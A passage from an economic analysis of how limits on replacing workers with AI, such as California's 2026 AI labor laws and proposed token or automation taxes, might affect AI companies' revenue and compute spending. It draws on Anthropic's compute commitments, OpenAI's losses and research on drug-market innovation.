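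Those general doubts are now widespread. In Bank of America's November survey, fund managers who said companies were investing too much outnumbered those who said too little by a record 38 percentage points, and 52 percent expected at least one of the biggest infrastructure companies to announce cutbacks within six months. Stringham (2026), in *Investor skepticism won’t end the AI era. It will fix it*, reads the survey as a sign that the market has begun to distinguish spending from results. If the doubters are right, more planned data centers are close to breaking even, and a limit on replacing workers would affect those projects most.

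## How closely compute spending follows revenue

A limit on replacing workers could immediately lower an AI company's revenue forecast, but the company can cut only the spending it hasn't committed to. Some companies could keep building for years using advertising profits or cash reserves, while others might lose their lenders within weeks.

### Cloud companies with other income

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft expect capital spending of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026 (EconoTimes, *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending*, 2026). *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports plans for up to $828 billion across five companies, including about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta.

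Analysts expected much less at the start of the year. Edwards (2026), in *The $600 billion wave of AI ‘capex’ growth boosting stocks*, reported that Goldman Sachs put AI capital spending at $398 billion for 2025 and forecast $539 billion for 2026, while Bank of America forecast $641 billion. Some analysts were already predicting slower growth, though such predictions have a poor record. Wells Fargo noted that growth over the previous twelve months had beaten the consensus forecast by 50 percentage points.

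Spending also held up when revenue disappointed. Lang and Uberti (2026) report in *The Week the Cracks in the AI Trade Grew Deeper* that in the last week of October, Alphabet reported slower growth in search advertising and Amazon's revenue fell short of analysts' estimates. Alphabet's shares fell 13 percent in their worst day on record. That same week, Meta raised the lower end of its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion. But with two months of the year left, these companies had presumably ordered most of what they would buy in 2026, so their budgets for 2027 and 2028 will be a better test of whether spending follows revenue.

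They now have less spare cash to protect those budgets. Lang and Uberti say Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital spending, is plunging. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) reports that free cash flow at Alphabet and Meta has turned negative. The $3 trillion in its title is Bloomberg's count of future spending commitments at these four companies and Oracle, including leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI.

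When free cash flow is close to zero, a small loss of earnings can greatly increase how much a company needs to borrow. Suppose a company generates $200 billion a year in operating cash and spends $205 billion on data centers, so it has to find $5 billion elsewhere. If a substitution limit costs it $5 billion in earnings from AI customers, its operating cash falls by only 2.5 percent, but the gap doubles to $10 billion. A company that size could easily borrow the extra money, but its willingness to do so would depend on what it expects its next data centers to earn. A limit would therefore affect its spending mainly by changing its forecasts.

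### What Anthropic has promised to pay

AI developers have no advertising business of that size to fall back on. Anthropic is the easiest to examine because it had to describe its contracts when it sold shares to the public.

Anthropic's compute costs haven't followed its revenue closely. Parekh reports that revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was nearly 15 times what it had been a year earlier, while compute costs were four times as high. In the third quarter, compute costs rose 77 percent and revenue rose 47 percent, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The company orders most of its capacity well before it knows how much customers will buy.

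EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that by November 10 Anthropic had $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing. About $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

Reports on the original October filing gave lower totals, mainly because they counted different contracts.

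| Total | Reported by | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| At least $475 billion | Kahn | Computing from cloud providers, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX, Nscale and Lambda |
| $542 billion to $567 billion | Forlini | $417 billion of agreements starting in 2026 or 2027, plus $125 billion to $150 billion of capacity starting between 2028 and 2031 |
| $630 billion | Tully | Seven contracts for cloud services and equipment leases |
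| Up to $750 billion | Kahn | The cloud purchases plus leases of chips |
| About $800 billion | Parekh | Commitments to each partner, including about $161 billion of chip leases through Broadcom |
| $900.9 billion | EconoTimes | All purchase and lease obligations in the November 10 filing |

Most of these figures are consistent with each other. The contracts with the six cloud providers named in the first row add up to about $469 billion, close to Kahn's lower total. Adding the $161 billion of Broadcom leases gives $630 billion, which matches the total for Tully's seven contracts. The capacity planned for 2028 to 2031 would bring the total to between $755 billion and $780 billion, so the $800 billion figure probably includes it. Anthropic left that capacity out of its own table of commitments because the cost depends on how much suppliers deliver and at what price.

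Tully found that Anthropic can't cancel about 70 percent of the $630 billion. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reports that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, though it pays only as they deliver it. These agreements run until 2033 or 2036. Anthropic can leave them only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the breach, according to Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*.

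The commitments due soonest are the firmest. Cape Fear Advisors report that $213.8 billion of the commitments in the November 2 filing either depend on conditions, such as the supplier finding financing, or can be terminated. Only $4.3 billion of that is due by September 2027. About 6 percent of the coming year's bill is therefore conditional or terminable, compared with about 25 percent of everything due later.

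### Why a cut could come late and go deep

Global Data Center Hub (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* that Anthropic buys compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available. If a law passed in January 2027 and the company immediately stopped ordering, capacity it had already ordered could keep arriving until the middle of 2028.

Fixed contracts can also make the eventual cut larger. Suppose a company spends two-thirds of its revenue on compute, and its revenue falls from $90 billion a year to $60 billion. If it could cancel its contracts freely, it would immediately cut compute spending from $60 billion a year to $40 billion. But if the contracts hold spending at $60 billion for two more years, it has to borrow $20 billion a year, or $40 billion in total. Repaying that over the following two years, even without interest, leaves only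 $20 billion a year for compute, which is a two-thirds cut instead of the one-third cut it would have made without the contracts.

A company with enough savings can avoid borrowing. Parekh puts Anthropic's cash and short-term investments at $131.7 billion at the end of June. The company raised another $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The total is about $213 billion, not counting fees or what the company has spent or earned since June.

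Even so, Anthropic can't afford its commitments without growing. At the third quarter's pace, its revenue is $68 billion a year, slightly less than the compute bill due in the next twelve months. After that, its compute commitments average about $117 billion a year through 2030. Its other costs, excluding a one-time charge for matching donations, run at about $23 billion a year. To cover both from sales, it would need about $140 billion a year, roughly twice its current revenue.

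If revenue stayed at $68 billion and Anthropic paid every bill without raising more money, its cash would last about three and a half years. If a limit cut that revenue by 20 percent, the cash would last about three years, and with a 40 percent cut, a little over two and a half. These estimates are rough because other costs would change too, but they suggest that a limit that stopped Anthropic's growth would do more damage than one that cut its existing sales and let the rest keep growing.

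Amodei said at the DealBook Summit in December 2025, two months before his warning about bankruptcy, that Anthropic tries to avoid such a shortage by planning around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile. The company therefore expects revenue to exceed that scenario about nine times in ten. EconoTimes also reports him saying that a company with too little compute faces the opposite danger of losing customers to its competitors.

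A company that plans for a bad outcome will react more to a threatened law than one that plans for the average. Suppose a company thinks next year's revenue could be anywhere between $50 billion and $250 billion, with every amount equally likely. The average is $150 billion, and the 10th percentile is $70 billion. It then learns that a law with a one-in-five chance of passing would cut that revenue by 40 percent. The average falls by 8 percent to $138 billion, but the 10th percentile falls by 12 percent to about $62 billion. If the company bases its orders on the 10th percentile, it would order 12 percent less compute, even though the law probably won't pass.

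### What Anthropic could cut sooner

Some of Anthropic's compute is easier to drop. In the third quarter, the company used $5 billion of capacity under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than its long-term contracts. According to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), that spending and a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations were the main reasons a $974 million operating profit in the second quarter became a $567 million loss.

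Ending its two agreements with SpaceX could give Anthropic its largest early saving. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, expected in December 2026. That is almost as much as Anthropic's annualized spending on all compute in the third quarter. Either company can end the agreements on 90 days' notice after initial periods that run until January and March 2027. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Anthropic could leave one agreement by early April 2027 and the other by the end of May.

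Anthropic might cancel its short-term compute contracts even if sales were strong, because it plans to replace them with cheaper long-term capacity. A cancellation in 2027 would therefore be poor evidence that a new rule against replacing workers with AI had reduced demand.

Anthropic has also started leasing some data centers early and ordering the chips later. Tully says chips and other equipment account for around 80 percent of a data center's cost. On a $50 billion project, Anthropic could therefore postpone about $40 billion of spending if forecasts worsened, but it would still owe rent on the building and possibly payments for power. Some of its power and data center agreements last 20 years.

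A modest loss of customers might not lead Anthropic to cut its compute spending at first, because it has more demand than it can serve. Nick Patience cites a November survey by the research firm Futurum in which 62 percent of companies using Claude said that usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days. The figure was 37 percent for ChatGPT and 32 percent for Google's Gemini. If a law stopped a call center from using Claude to replace its agents, Anthropic could sell the same capacity to a customer that had been waiting. Its revenue would start to fall only when it ran out of such customers.

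A longer revenue shortfall could also reduce Anthropic's financing. Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion more through 2030, but Zinner reports that access depends partly on Anthropic's revenue over the preceding twelve months, and Google can delay the money if revenue misses its targets, which could be when Anthropic needs it most. Amazon's additional $15 billion depends on compute milestones instead. Both amounts are small compared with Anthropic's current cash.

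### OpenAI's dependence on investors

OpenAI's compute spending depends much more on new funding. Its adjusted operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Its losses were similar relative to revenue in the first quarter, when it lost about $1.22 for every dollar of revenue, according to a report by The Information cited in Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months before, although OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

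If a limit cut OpenAI's revenue by a tenth and its costs stayed the same, its quarterly loss would grow by $1 billion, or about 9 percent, which wouldn't change its finances much by itself. But sales cover less than half of OpenAI's costs, so it can maintain its spending only while investors and lenders believe later revenue will repay them. A law that made them doubt this could reduce OpenAI's compute spending before it blocked many sales.

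### What the November sell-off shows

Investors showed some of that doubt on November 5, two days after Democrats won both houses of Congress. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reported that the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, was down 5.9 percent at the time of writing and that its companies were on course to lose more than $2 trillion in value.

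Reuters reported fears that the Democrats' victory would stall construction of AI infrastructure. UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30 percent of the US data center capacity expected in 2028. Investors also doubted that AI spending would earn an adequate return and that smaller data center companies could keep raising money after interest rates rose late in the summer. Reuters did not list limits on replacing workers among the causes.

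Some investors may have feared such limits anyway, but the election made job rules and restrictions on data centers more likely at the same time. There had also been other bad news in the preceding weeks. On October 30 Intel's shares fell 29 percent after it forecast a long slowdown in personal computer sales, and Tom's Hardware's *Intel’s woes wipe out $1 trillion of semiconductor market cap* links the fall in other chip stocks to the same problem. CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026) reports that technology shares slipped in September after AI executives called for slower development.

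Even the market's first response to the election is unclear. Oreskovic (2026), in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, says shares rallied on November 4, while Reuters describes a broad sell-off in technology stocks that day, except for the largest cloud companies.

The stock losses on November 5 fit fears of restrictions on data center construction better than fears of limits on replacing workers. AMD fell 15 percent, Nvidia 9 percent and three data center operators more than 14 percent each, but Amazon fell only 2.5 percent and Alphabet 2 percent. Restrictions on new data centers make existing ones scarcer, which partly protects companies that already own many. A limit on replacing workers would reduce demand, making existing data centers less valuable. But chipmakers would lose orders in both cases, so their share prices don't help distinguish between the two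 fears. The price of renting AI chips would be a better guide, because it should rise if construction slows and fall if demand weakens.

Spending plans changed less than share prices, and no company in the reports cited here announced a smaller budget. Oreskovic reports that the analyst Dan Ives still expected the big technology companies to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027. But he now expected growth to peak that year instead of in 2028 or 2029, and he thought at least a tenth of the 800 to 1,000 AI data centers planned in the US would be dropped. Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said every large cloud company was considering whether to build abroad. Reuters also cites a Bloomberg report that Microsoft was tightening its oversight of some projects run by smaller providers.

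Two weeks later, Anthropic raised a record sum by selling shares at $83 each, above its proposed range of $70 to $78. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that the shares closed at just over $97 on their first day of trading, while US indexes were at seven-month lows. The sale valued the company at nearly $1.5 trillion, less than the $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion Tully had reported as its expected value in October. Investors had become more cautious about AI, but they were still willing to fund years of Anthropic's compute.

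### Who would cut first

Smaller cloud providers would probably cut spending first, because they borrow heavily and have little other income. Patience reports that CoreWeave's unsecured bonds yield about 15 percent. If new projects had to earn that much, the weaker of the two $50 billion data centers described earlier would be worth only $50.3 billion, so a 1 percent fall in expected earnings would be enough to stop it.

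Financing problems are already affecting some of Anthropic's suppliers. Anthropic may end a $34.9 billion contract with Lambda, which missed a deadline to secure a data center lease. Up to $44.6 billion of capacity from Nscale depends on financing that Nscale hasn't found. Nvidia has said it will be "disciplined and selective" in supporting such companies. If limits on replacing workers with AI made lenders even slightly more cautious, Anthropic could lose capacity it still wanted to buy.

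OpenAI would cut spending next if it needed to raise money soon after investors lowered their forecasts. Anthropic has the cash to wait, but it could leave the SpaceX agreements within about six months and order less capacity for the following year. The large cloud companies could keep spending the longest. They would probably finish most of the data centers they had started and cut the ones planned for a year or two later. Meta would have the least reason to cut because it relies least on outside AI customers.

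A limit passed in 2027 would therefore reduce compute mainly from 2028 onward, although a credible threat of one could affect orders sooner.

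## Which limits exist and how much revenue they could block

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed four laws on AI at work on September 30, 2026, and the state will start enforcing them in 2027. Merchant (2026), in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, concedes that they are also some of the only AI labor protections in the country. Associated Press' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) lists job losses among the threats they address, but none of the four stops an employer from replacing a worker with AI. Other laws that Newsom signed that month reserve work for people, but only in education and health care.

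### California's rules on dismissals and layoffs

The first law, SB 947, bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to decide whom to discipline or fire, according to the text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). If an employer relies mainly on such a system, a person must check the result against other evidence, such as personnel files or a supervisor's evaluation, and the worker must receive written notice. The law takes effect on July 1, 2027, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation.

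SB 947 covers software that judges workers, not software that does their work, and the main product it blocks is software that fires people without human review. If the manager of the invented call center decides herself to give half the contacts to AI and dismiss 100 agents, the law doesn't apply. If she let software choose which 100 to dismiss, someone would have to review the choices, but all 100 could still lose their jobs. Breaking the law in all 100 cases would cost the center $50,000 in civil penalties, plus any damages a court awarded, while replacing the agents saves it $2 million a year.

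The second law, SB 951, expands the layoff notice that California already required. An employer with at least 75 people at a site must give 60 days' notice before laying off 50 or more of them within 30 days. If AI or other automation is a substantial cause, the notice must now also list the number of jobs affected, the tasks the technology will take over and the type of system (CalMatters, *SB 951*, 2026). The law's text sets no start date. California laws without one normally take effect on January 1, but *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) gives July 2027.

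A 60-day wait would make the AI company lose, one time, about $500,000 of the $3 million the call center pays it each year. But the wait existed before SB 951, so the new law adds paperwork but no delay.

Earlier drafts went further. One required 90 days' notice and applied to layoffs of 25 people or a quarter of the workforce, whichever was less. Larger employers would have had to give displaced workers the first chance at other jobs in the company. Employers would also have had to notify the state when they permanently stopped hiring for a job because of AI. Lawmakers removed all of this and instead ordered a report on AI and hiring, due by January 2028. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951 (Reyes)* (2026) had warned in July that policymakers lacked reliable data on AI's part in layoffs and hiring freezes. The final law will help provide data on layoffs but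 much less on hiring freezes. Even so, the California Chamber of Commerce opposed both SB 947 and SB 951, citing compliance costs and possible penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

### Jobs that California reserves for people

SB 928 comes closer to banning replacement. It requires every faculty member and instructor of record (the teacher officially responsible for a course) at California State University to be a person, so the university can't offer a course that an AI system teaches on its own. The office of Senator Sabrina Cervantes, who wrote the bill, announced that Newsom had signed it.

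The university can still buy AI. The Assembly Committee on Higher Education's *SB 928 (Cervantes)* (2026) notes that the bill lets university employees use AI tools to help them do their work and serve students. Suppose AI takes over most of the grading for ten lecturers who each teach 40 students. The university could then have five lecturers teach 80 students each. Every course would still have a human instructor, but half the jobs would be gone. SB 928 protects the role but lets the university decide how many people to employ in it.

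Merchant describes two other laws of this kind. One requires public school employees and contractors to be human. The other requires licensed health workers to make the decisions in clinical settings, so a hospital could use AI to suggest a treatment but not to choose one. Under these laws too, an employer might need fewer people if AI let each of them handle more cases. An older California law limits that for hospital nurses by setting minimum staffing levels, such as one nurse for every two patients in intensive care. Even if AI halves the time a nurse spends on records, the hospital still needs the same number of nurses. A staffing ratio therefore limits substitution much more than a rule that a human must be in charge.

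California also pays some employers to keep people. A new tax credit gives local news organizations $20,000 a year for each of their first five full-time reporters and $15,000 for each additional one. An employer that replaces a reporter with AI loses the credit. At the call center, where replacing an agent saves $20,000 a year, a $20,000 credit would cancel the savings. But the program covers a small industry, and the state also pays for reporters whom employers would have kept anyway.

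Newsom vetoed a bill that would have made public employers give unions 45 days' notice before buying or introducing AI that affected their members. The notice period would have directly delayed some sales.

### Disclosure rules and bills in Congress

New York began asking employers in 2025 to disclose whether AI contributed to a mass layoff. Giella reports that no employer filed a notice citing AI in the year after the change. Connecticut's rule, which requires layoff notices to address AI and other technological change, took effect in October 2026, so there is little data on it yet.

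The lack of notices in New York seems inconsistent with what employers say elsewhere. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 142,393 US job cuts that employers attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21 percent of all announced cuts. New York has about 6 percent of US jobs, so its proportional share would be nearly 9,000. Some of those layoffs would have been too small to require a notice, but a count of zero suggests that employers aren't reporting the cause consistently. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, says New York hasn't made clear what counts or whether an answer is mandatory.

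Even a complete national count might involve little revenue. If Anthropic and OpenAI collected $30,000 a year for each of those 142,393 jobs, the total would be $4.3 billion, or 4 percent of their combined annual revenue at the latest quarterly pace. At $1,000 per job, the share would be about 0.1 percent.

A bill in Congress, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, would require companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department, but it wouldn't forbid or tax any layoff. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in 2025, and three House members introduced a version in June 2026. Neither version has become law, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them if they don't pass before the new Congress meets in January.

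Senator Sanders's robot tax is also still a proposal. Another of his bills, the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, would start a public investment fund with a one-time tax on large AI companies, based on their stock. The tax could make these companies less attractive to investors, but its amount wouldn't depend on how many workers their customers replaced. According to a Newsweek headline that ran alongside Giella's article, Sanders had declared a national emergency over AI and demanded a ban. A ban on developing AI would slow frontier companies directly, whatever happened to jobs.

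A tax has a better chance in the Senate than a ban on replacing workers with AI. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* points out that Congress can pass major tax bills through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate, while most other bills need 60 of 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. President Trump would still have to sign the tax, or Congress would have to override his veto.

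### Chinese rulings and a US ports contract

Chinese law limits when employers can dismiss workers to replace them with AI. In a case that Beijing's labor authorities published in December 2025, arbitrators ruled against a company that had switched to AI and dismissed a worker who collected map data by hand. Chinese law lets an employer end a contract when a major change in outside circumstances makes it impossible to carry out. The arbitrators decided that adopting AI was the company's own business choice and didn't qualify as such a change. A court in Hangzhou later sided with another worker, who had refused a lower-paid job after AI took over his tasks.

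These rulings guide other courts and arbitrators but don't forbid automation. A Chinese employer can retrain workers, move them to reasonable alternative jobs, negotiate their departure or leave vacancies unfilled. It can also dismiss a worker unlawfully and pay compensation, which is generally two months' wages for each year of service if the worker doesn't seek reinstatement. If the worker has five years of service and AI does the job for 60 percent of the wage, the employer owes ten months' wages but saves 4.8 months' wages a year, so it recovers the cost in just over two years. Anthropic and OpenAI don't offer their services in China, so the rulings affect Chinese developers' revenue rather than theirs.

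The contract for dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts is stricter about the technology itself. Members of the International Longshoremen's Association ratified it in February 2025, and it runs until September 30, 2030. It bars equipment that works without any human involvement and lets ports introduce partly automated equipment only on terms that protect jobs. The union has more power to enforce these terms than most call center agents would, since its three-day strike in October 2024 shut ports from Maine to Texas. But the automation it resists is mainly cranes and vehicles, which port operators buy from machinery makers, so the contract probably costs frontier AI companies almost no revenue.

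Unions can also agree to waive SB 947 for the workers they represent, if the collective agreement does so explicitly and provides its own protection from management by algorithm.

### What token and automation taxes would charge for

Governments could tax AI at several points between the data center and the employer. The table lists the main options, drawn from *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* and *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026). *Position* argues that researchers should work out how to tax tokens.

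| What the government taxes | Who pays the government | How someone could avoid the tax |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs or layoffs due to automation | The employer | Stop hiring instead of dismissing people, or give another reason for the cuts |
| Tokens that customers use | The AI company, which may raise its prices | Under-report tokens, or run a downloadable model in-house |
| Purchases of data center computing | The buyer, usually through the data center operator | Build its own data center, or compute abroad |
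| AI profits above a threshold | The AI company | Attribute profits to other products, or report them in another country |

Only the first option specifically targets replacement, and it is the hardest to administer. Irwin and colleagues rate automation taxes low for ease of auditing because the government has to establish that automation caused a layoff. New York's lack of notices suggests that few employers would volunteer that information.

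A token tax is easier to base on existing records. Irwin and colleagues propose a surcharge on what an AI company bills for tokens. At a 10 percent rate, the company would owe 10 cents on every $1 it bills. The tax would apply where the customer is, so a company couldn't avoid it by moving the model to a data center abroad. The government would rely on the cloud provider that runs the model to check the figures. The provider would first try to verify the token count from outside the model. If that failed, it would charge a standard amount for that type of model, and as a last resort independent auditors would inspect how the model produced its output.

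Irwin and colleagues rate this tax as highly auditable, but they acknowledge that the first two checks don't work yet. An AI company could count the same text as fewer tokens, secretly use a cheaper model, or hide the tokens a model generates while reasoning. An employer could avoid the tax altogether by downloading a model and running it on its own chips. To catch that, Irwin and colleagues suggest researching an international registry of advanced chips, which would be a much larger undertaking than collecting a sales tax.

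Like Korinek and Lockwood, they exempt sales between businesses, so most replacement of workers would go untaxed and most of the tax would fall on consumer products such as ChatGPT subscriptions.

Without the exemption, a 10 percent tax would add $300,000 to the call center's $3 million AI bill. Replacing the agents would still save $1.7 million a year, and the tax would have to reach about 67 percent to erase the savings. If AI cost 10 cents per contact, the center would pay $100,000 for AI and save $4.9 million, so the tax would have to reach 4,900 percent. An automation tax of $49,000 per job would also erase those savings. A percentage tax on tokens therefore protects jobs least when AI is cheapest, which is when employers have the strongest reason to replace people.

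Irwin and colleagues prefer taxing tokens to taxing computation because a developer that halved the computation behind each answer would also halve its computation tax, even though each answer would still displace as much work. But their token tax is a percentage of the price, so it would also fall if competition made the developer pass its savings on to customers. A fixed charge per token would avoid this problem.

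They take seriously the objection that a token tax could discourage innovation, and cite evidence that high taxes reduce patenting and lead inventors to move. In response, they propose exempting smaller companies and phasing in the tax once AI profits become very large. Frontier AI companies would still face the tax later, and investors who expect it might invest less before it begins.

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* describes two ways an AI tax could reduce investment in the country that imposes it. Higher costs of developing and deploying AI may lead companies that stay to spend less on research. Companies that can leave may move training, data centers or reported profits to places with lower taxes. The paper doesn't estimate the size of either effect. Only the first would clearly slow frontier AI worldwide, since the second could leave total investment unchanged.

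The same paper suggests taxing whatever companies market as AI, to stop them from relabeling it as ordinary software. A company that dropped the AI label to lower its tax bill would then weaken its pitch to investors. For example, Anthropic compares its market to the world's knowledge work, so it would be awkward for the company to tell tax authorities that it sells ordinary software.

### Ways around a limit

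The easiest way for an employer to avoid a rule on dismissals is to stop hiring. If 3 percent of the call center's agents left each month and the center hired no one, it would go from 200 agents to about 100 in 23 months without dismissing anyone. The AI company would take on the work gradually and collect about $2.6 million less over that period than if the center had replaced all 100 agents at once. After that, it would receive the full $3 million a year. A rule that only protects existing workers would therefore cost the AI company less than one year's fee, though a long delay could still matter for a data center whose chips are aging.

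A bank that may not replace its own agents could also hire an outside company whose service already runs on AI. An early draft of SB 951 counted ending a contract because of automation as a form of displacement, but the final law doesn't. Or the bank could keep a few agents, call them reviewers and have them approve replies that AI writes. If each reviewer approves ten times as many replies as an agent used to write, the center needs a tenth of the staff, and the bank can still truthfully say that a person handles every contact.

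Lawmakers might try to prevent this by requiring AI companies to build models that can only assist people. That probably isn't possible, because the ability that makes a model a good assistant usually makes it a good replacement too. If a model drafts replies for a call center agent to approve, it does most of the work of replying, and the call center can remove the approval step without changing the model.

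Using AI to assist workers may make it easier to replace them later. When an agent corrects a draft, the correction records something the model couldn't do. If the employer or the AI company keeps enough of these corrections, it can train a model that needs fewer of them, which makes the agent less necessary. This won't happen in every job, since customers may still want a person's attention or someone to hold responsible. But where it does, a rule that favors assistance today could increase the number of jobs AI can do in a few years.

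A law meant to keep people employed therefore has to regulate staffing, as a nurse ratio does, or control what companies may do with records of people's work. Staffing ratios are hard to set for jobs without a stable workload. Nobody knows how many programmers a software company should have, and a number chosen today could stop it from cutting jobs even for reasons unrelated to AI.

### How much of the wage bill the laws cover

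Even if employers found no way around the California laws, the laws would protect only a small part of the work that AI companies hope to automate. SB 928 covers California State University's faculty of about 29,000. At a generous $100,000 each, they earn $2.9 billion a year, or about 0.02 percent of the roughly $13 trillion that US employers pay in wages and salaries.

The public school law is much broader. If California's schools employ about 600,000 people at an average of $75,000, their pay totals $45 billion. Together the two laws would then cover about 0.37 percent of US wages. The pay covered by the clinical law is harder to estimate because the law reserves decisions rather than whole jobs, but if it fully protected another $100 billion in pay, the total would be 1.1 percent.

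The table shows how much revenue each law would block if it stopped all replacement in the jobs it covers. For these estimates, we assume that 40 percent of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined $108 billion in annual revenue comes from replacing workers, which was the high case in the earlier estimate. We also assume that all of this replacement revenue comes from US employers, in proportion to the wages they pay.

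| Laws | Wages covered | Share of US wages | AI revenue blocked per year | Share of combined revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State university faculty | $2.9 billion | 0.02 percent | $10 million | 0.01 percent |
| Adding public school staff | $48 billion | 0.37 percent | $160 million | 0.15 percent |
| Adding $100 billion of clinical pay | $148 billion | 1.1 percent | $490 million | 0.5 percent |

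The true amounts are probably far smaller. KALW's *New bill would halt AI from replacing Cal State professors* (2026) found few examples of Cal State trying to replace faculty with AI, so SB 928 mostly blocks sales that nobody was making yet. The law lets employees keep using AI tools, and Cal State has signed and since renewed a $17 million contract with OpenAI. That permitted contract is worth more than the annual revenue the law could block, even on these generous assumptions.

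A limit would need to cover far more work to affect investment on its own. The weaker data center in the earlier example stopped being worth building when its earnings fell by about 7.5 percent. If 40 percent of its earnings came from replacing workers, a limit would have to cover about 19 percent of wages to cause that drop. If AI companies recovered half of the lost revenue by selling for permitted uses, the limit would have to cover about 38 percent.

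Wages are an imperfect guide to how much revenue a limit could block, because employers spend much more on AI for some jobs than for others. Software developers earn only about 2 percent of US wages, but coding is probably where customers spend most on AI for work that people recently did. A strict limit on replacing programmers could therefore cost AI companies more than a strict limit covering every teacher and nurse in the country. None of the laws, bills or rulings described here singles out programmers for protection.

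### What Anthropic tells investors

Companies that sell shares to the US public have to disclose the main risks to their business. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's October filing spends 93 of its 335 pages on these risks, while SpaceX's spent 38 of more than 250. Anthropic warns that its models could improve faster than its safety measures, which could make "regulatory intervention" more likely and hurt the business. It also warns that a serious accident with another company's frontier model could harm Anthropic.

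*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) highlights two political risks, Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and possible nationalization. In the filing, Anthropic says the dispute could lead customers to delay or abandon purchases. A substitution limit would reduce revenue in the same way. Anthropic also warns that AI could concentrate wealth in ways that harm society, a concern that could lead to job protections or taxes.

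Neither article mentions a rule against replacing workers. That is weak evidence about what Anthropic expects, because reporters summarizing 93 pages of risks will mention human extinction rather than employment law. Even a long warning about job rules would be weak evidence, since lawyers list unlikely risks to protect a company from lawsuits and seldom say how probable they are.

In public, the heads of AI companies have been more willing to discuss taxes. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* notes that Amodei has emphasized using taxes to redistribute income if AI displaces workers, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has proposed a fund to share the gains from owning AI. Both ideas would take a share of the money after AI companies had earned it, and employers could still buy AI to replace people.

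## What happened when other technologies lost part of their market

No government has yet blocked a large share of AI revenue, so the best evidence on how developers would respond comes from other industries. Economists have measured how market size affects innovation most carefully in the drug industry. Like AI developers, drug companies spend heavily on products that may fail, and public records show what they develop.

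### How new drugs follow their markets

A good new drug creates its own sales, so comparing sales with the number of new drugs isn't enough to show whether larger markets lead to more innovation. In *Market Size in Innovation* (2004), Acemoglu and Linn avoided this problem by using changes in market size that drugmakers couldn't have caused. They held fixed how much people of each age used each category of drug, then calculated how much each US market would have grown or shrunk between 1970 and 2000 as the baby boomers aged and incomes changed. Fewer new drugs appeared in categories used mostly by the young, whose markets were shrinking, and more appeared in categories used mostly by the middle-aged.

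When this potential market grew by 1 percent, companies introduced about 4 percent more new non-generic drugs. The response looks so large mainly because actual sales grew by about 4 percent for each 1 percent of potential growth. A 1 percent increase in actual sales led to about 1 percent more new drugs.

Economists call this ratio an elasticity. If the elasticity is 0.5, a market that shrinks by 10 percent gets 5 percent less innovation.

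In Acemoglu and Linn's model, research can fall by a larger percentage than the market does. The company with the best drug earns all the profit until a rival overtakes it. Suppose a discovery costs $1 billion on average, the best drug earns $300 million a year, and investors require a 10 percent return. Companies keep starting research until a discovery is worth only what it costs. That happens when the leader has a 20 percent chance of being overtaken each year, because $300 million divided by 0.30 (the required return plus that chance) is $1 billion. If the market shrinks by 10 percent, the profit falls to $270 million and research slows until the chance is 17 percent, so new drugs arrive 15 percent less often. If the profit fell below $100 million, nobody would do research.

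AI models are also soon overtaken, so a developer with a smaller market would gain something if its rivals slowed down too. But the economic model assumes that anyone can start competing, which keeps profits low. Few companies can afford to train frontier models, so a developer with a comfortable profit margin could accept less profit and keep training.

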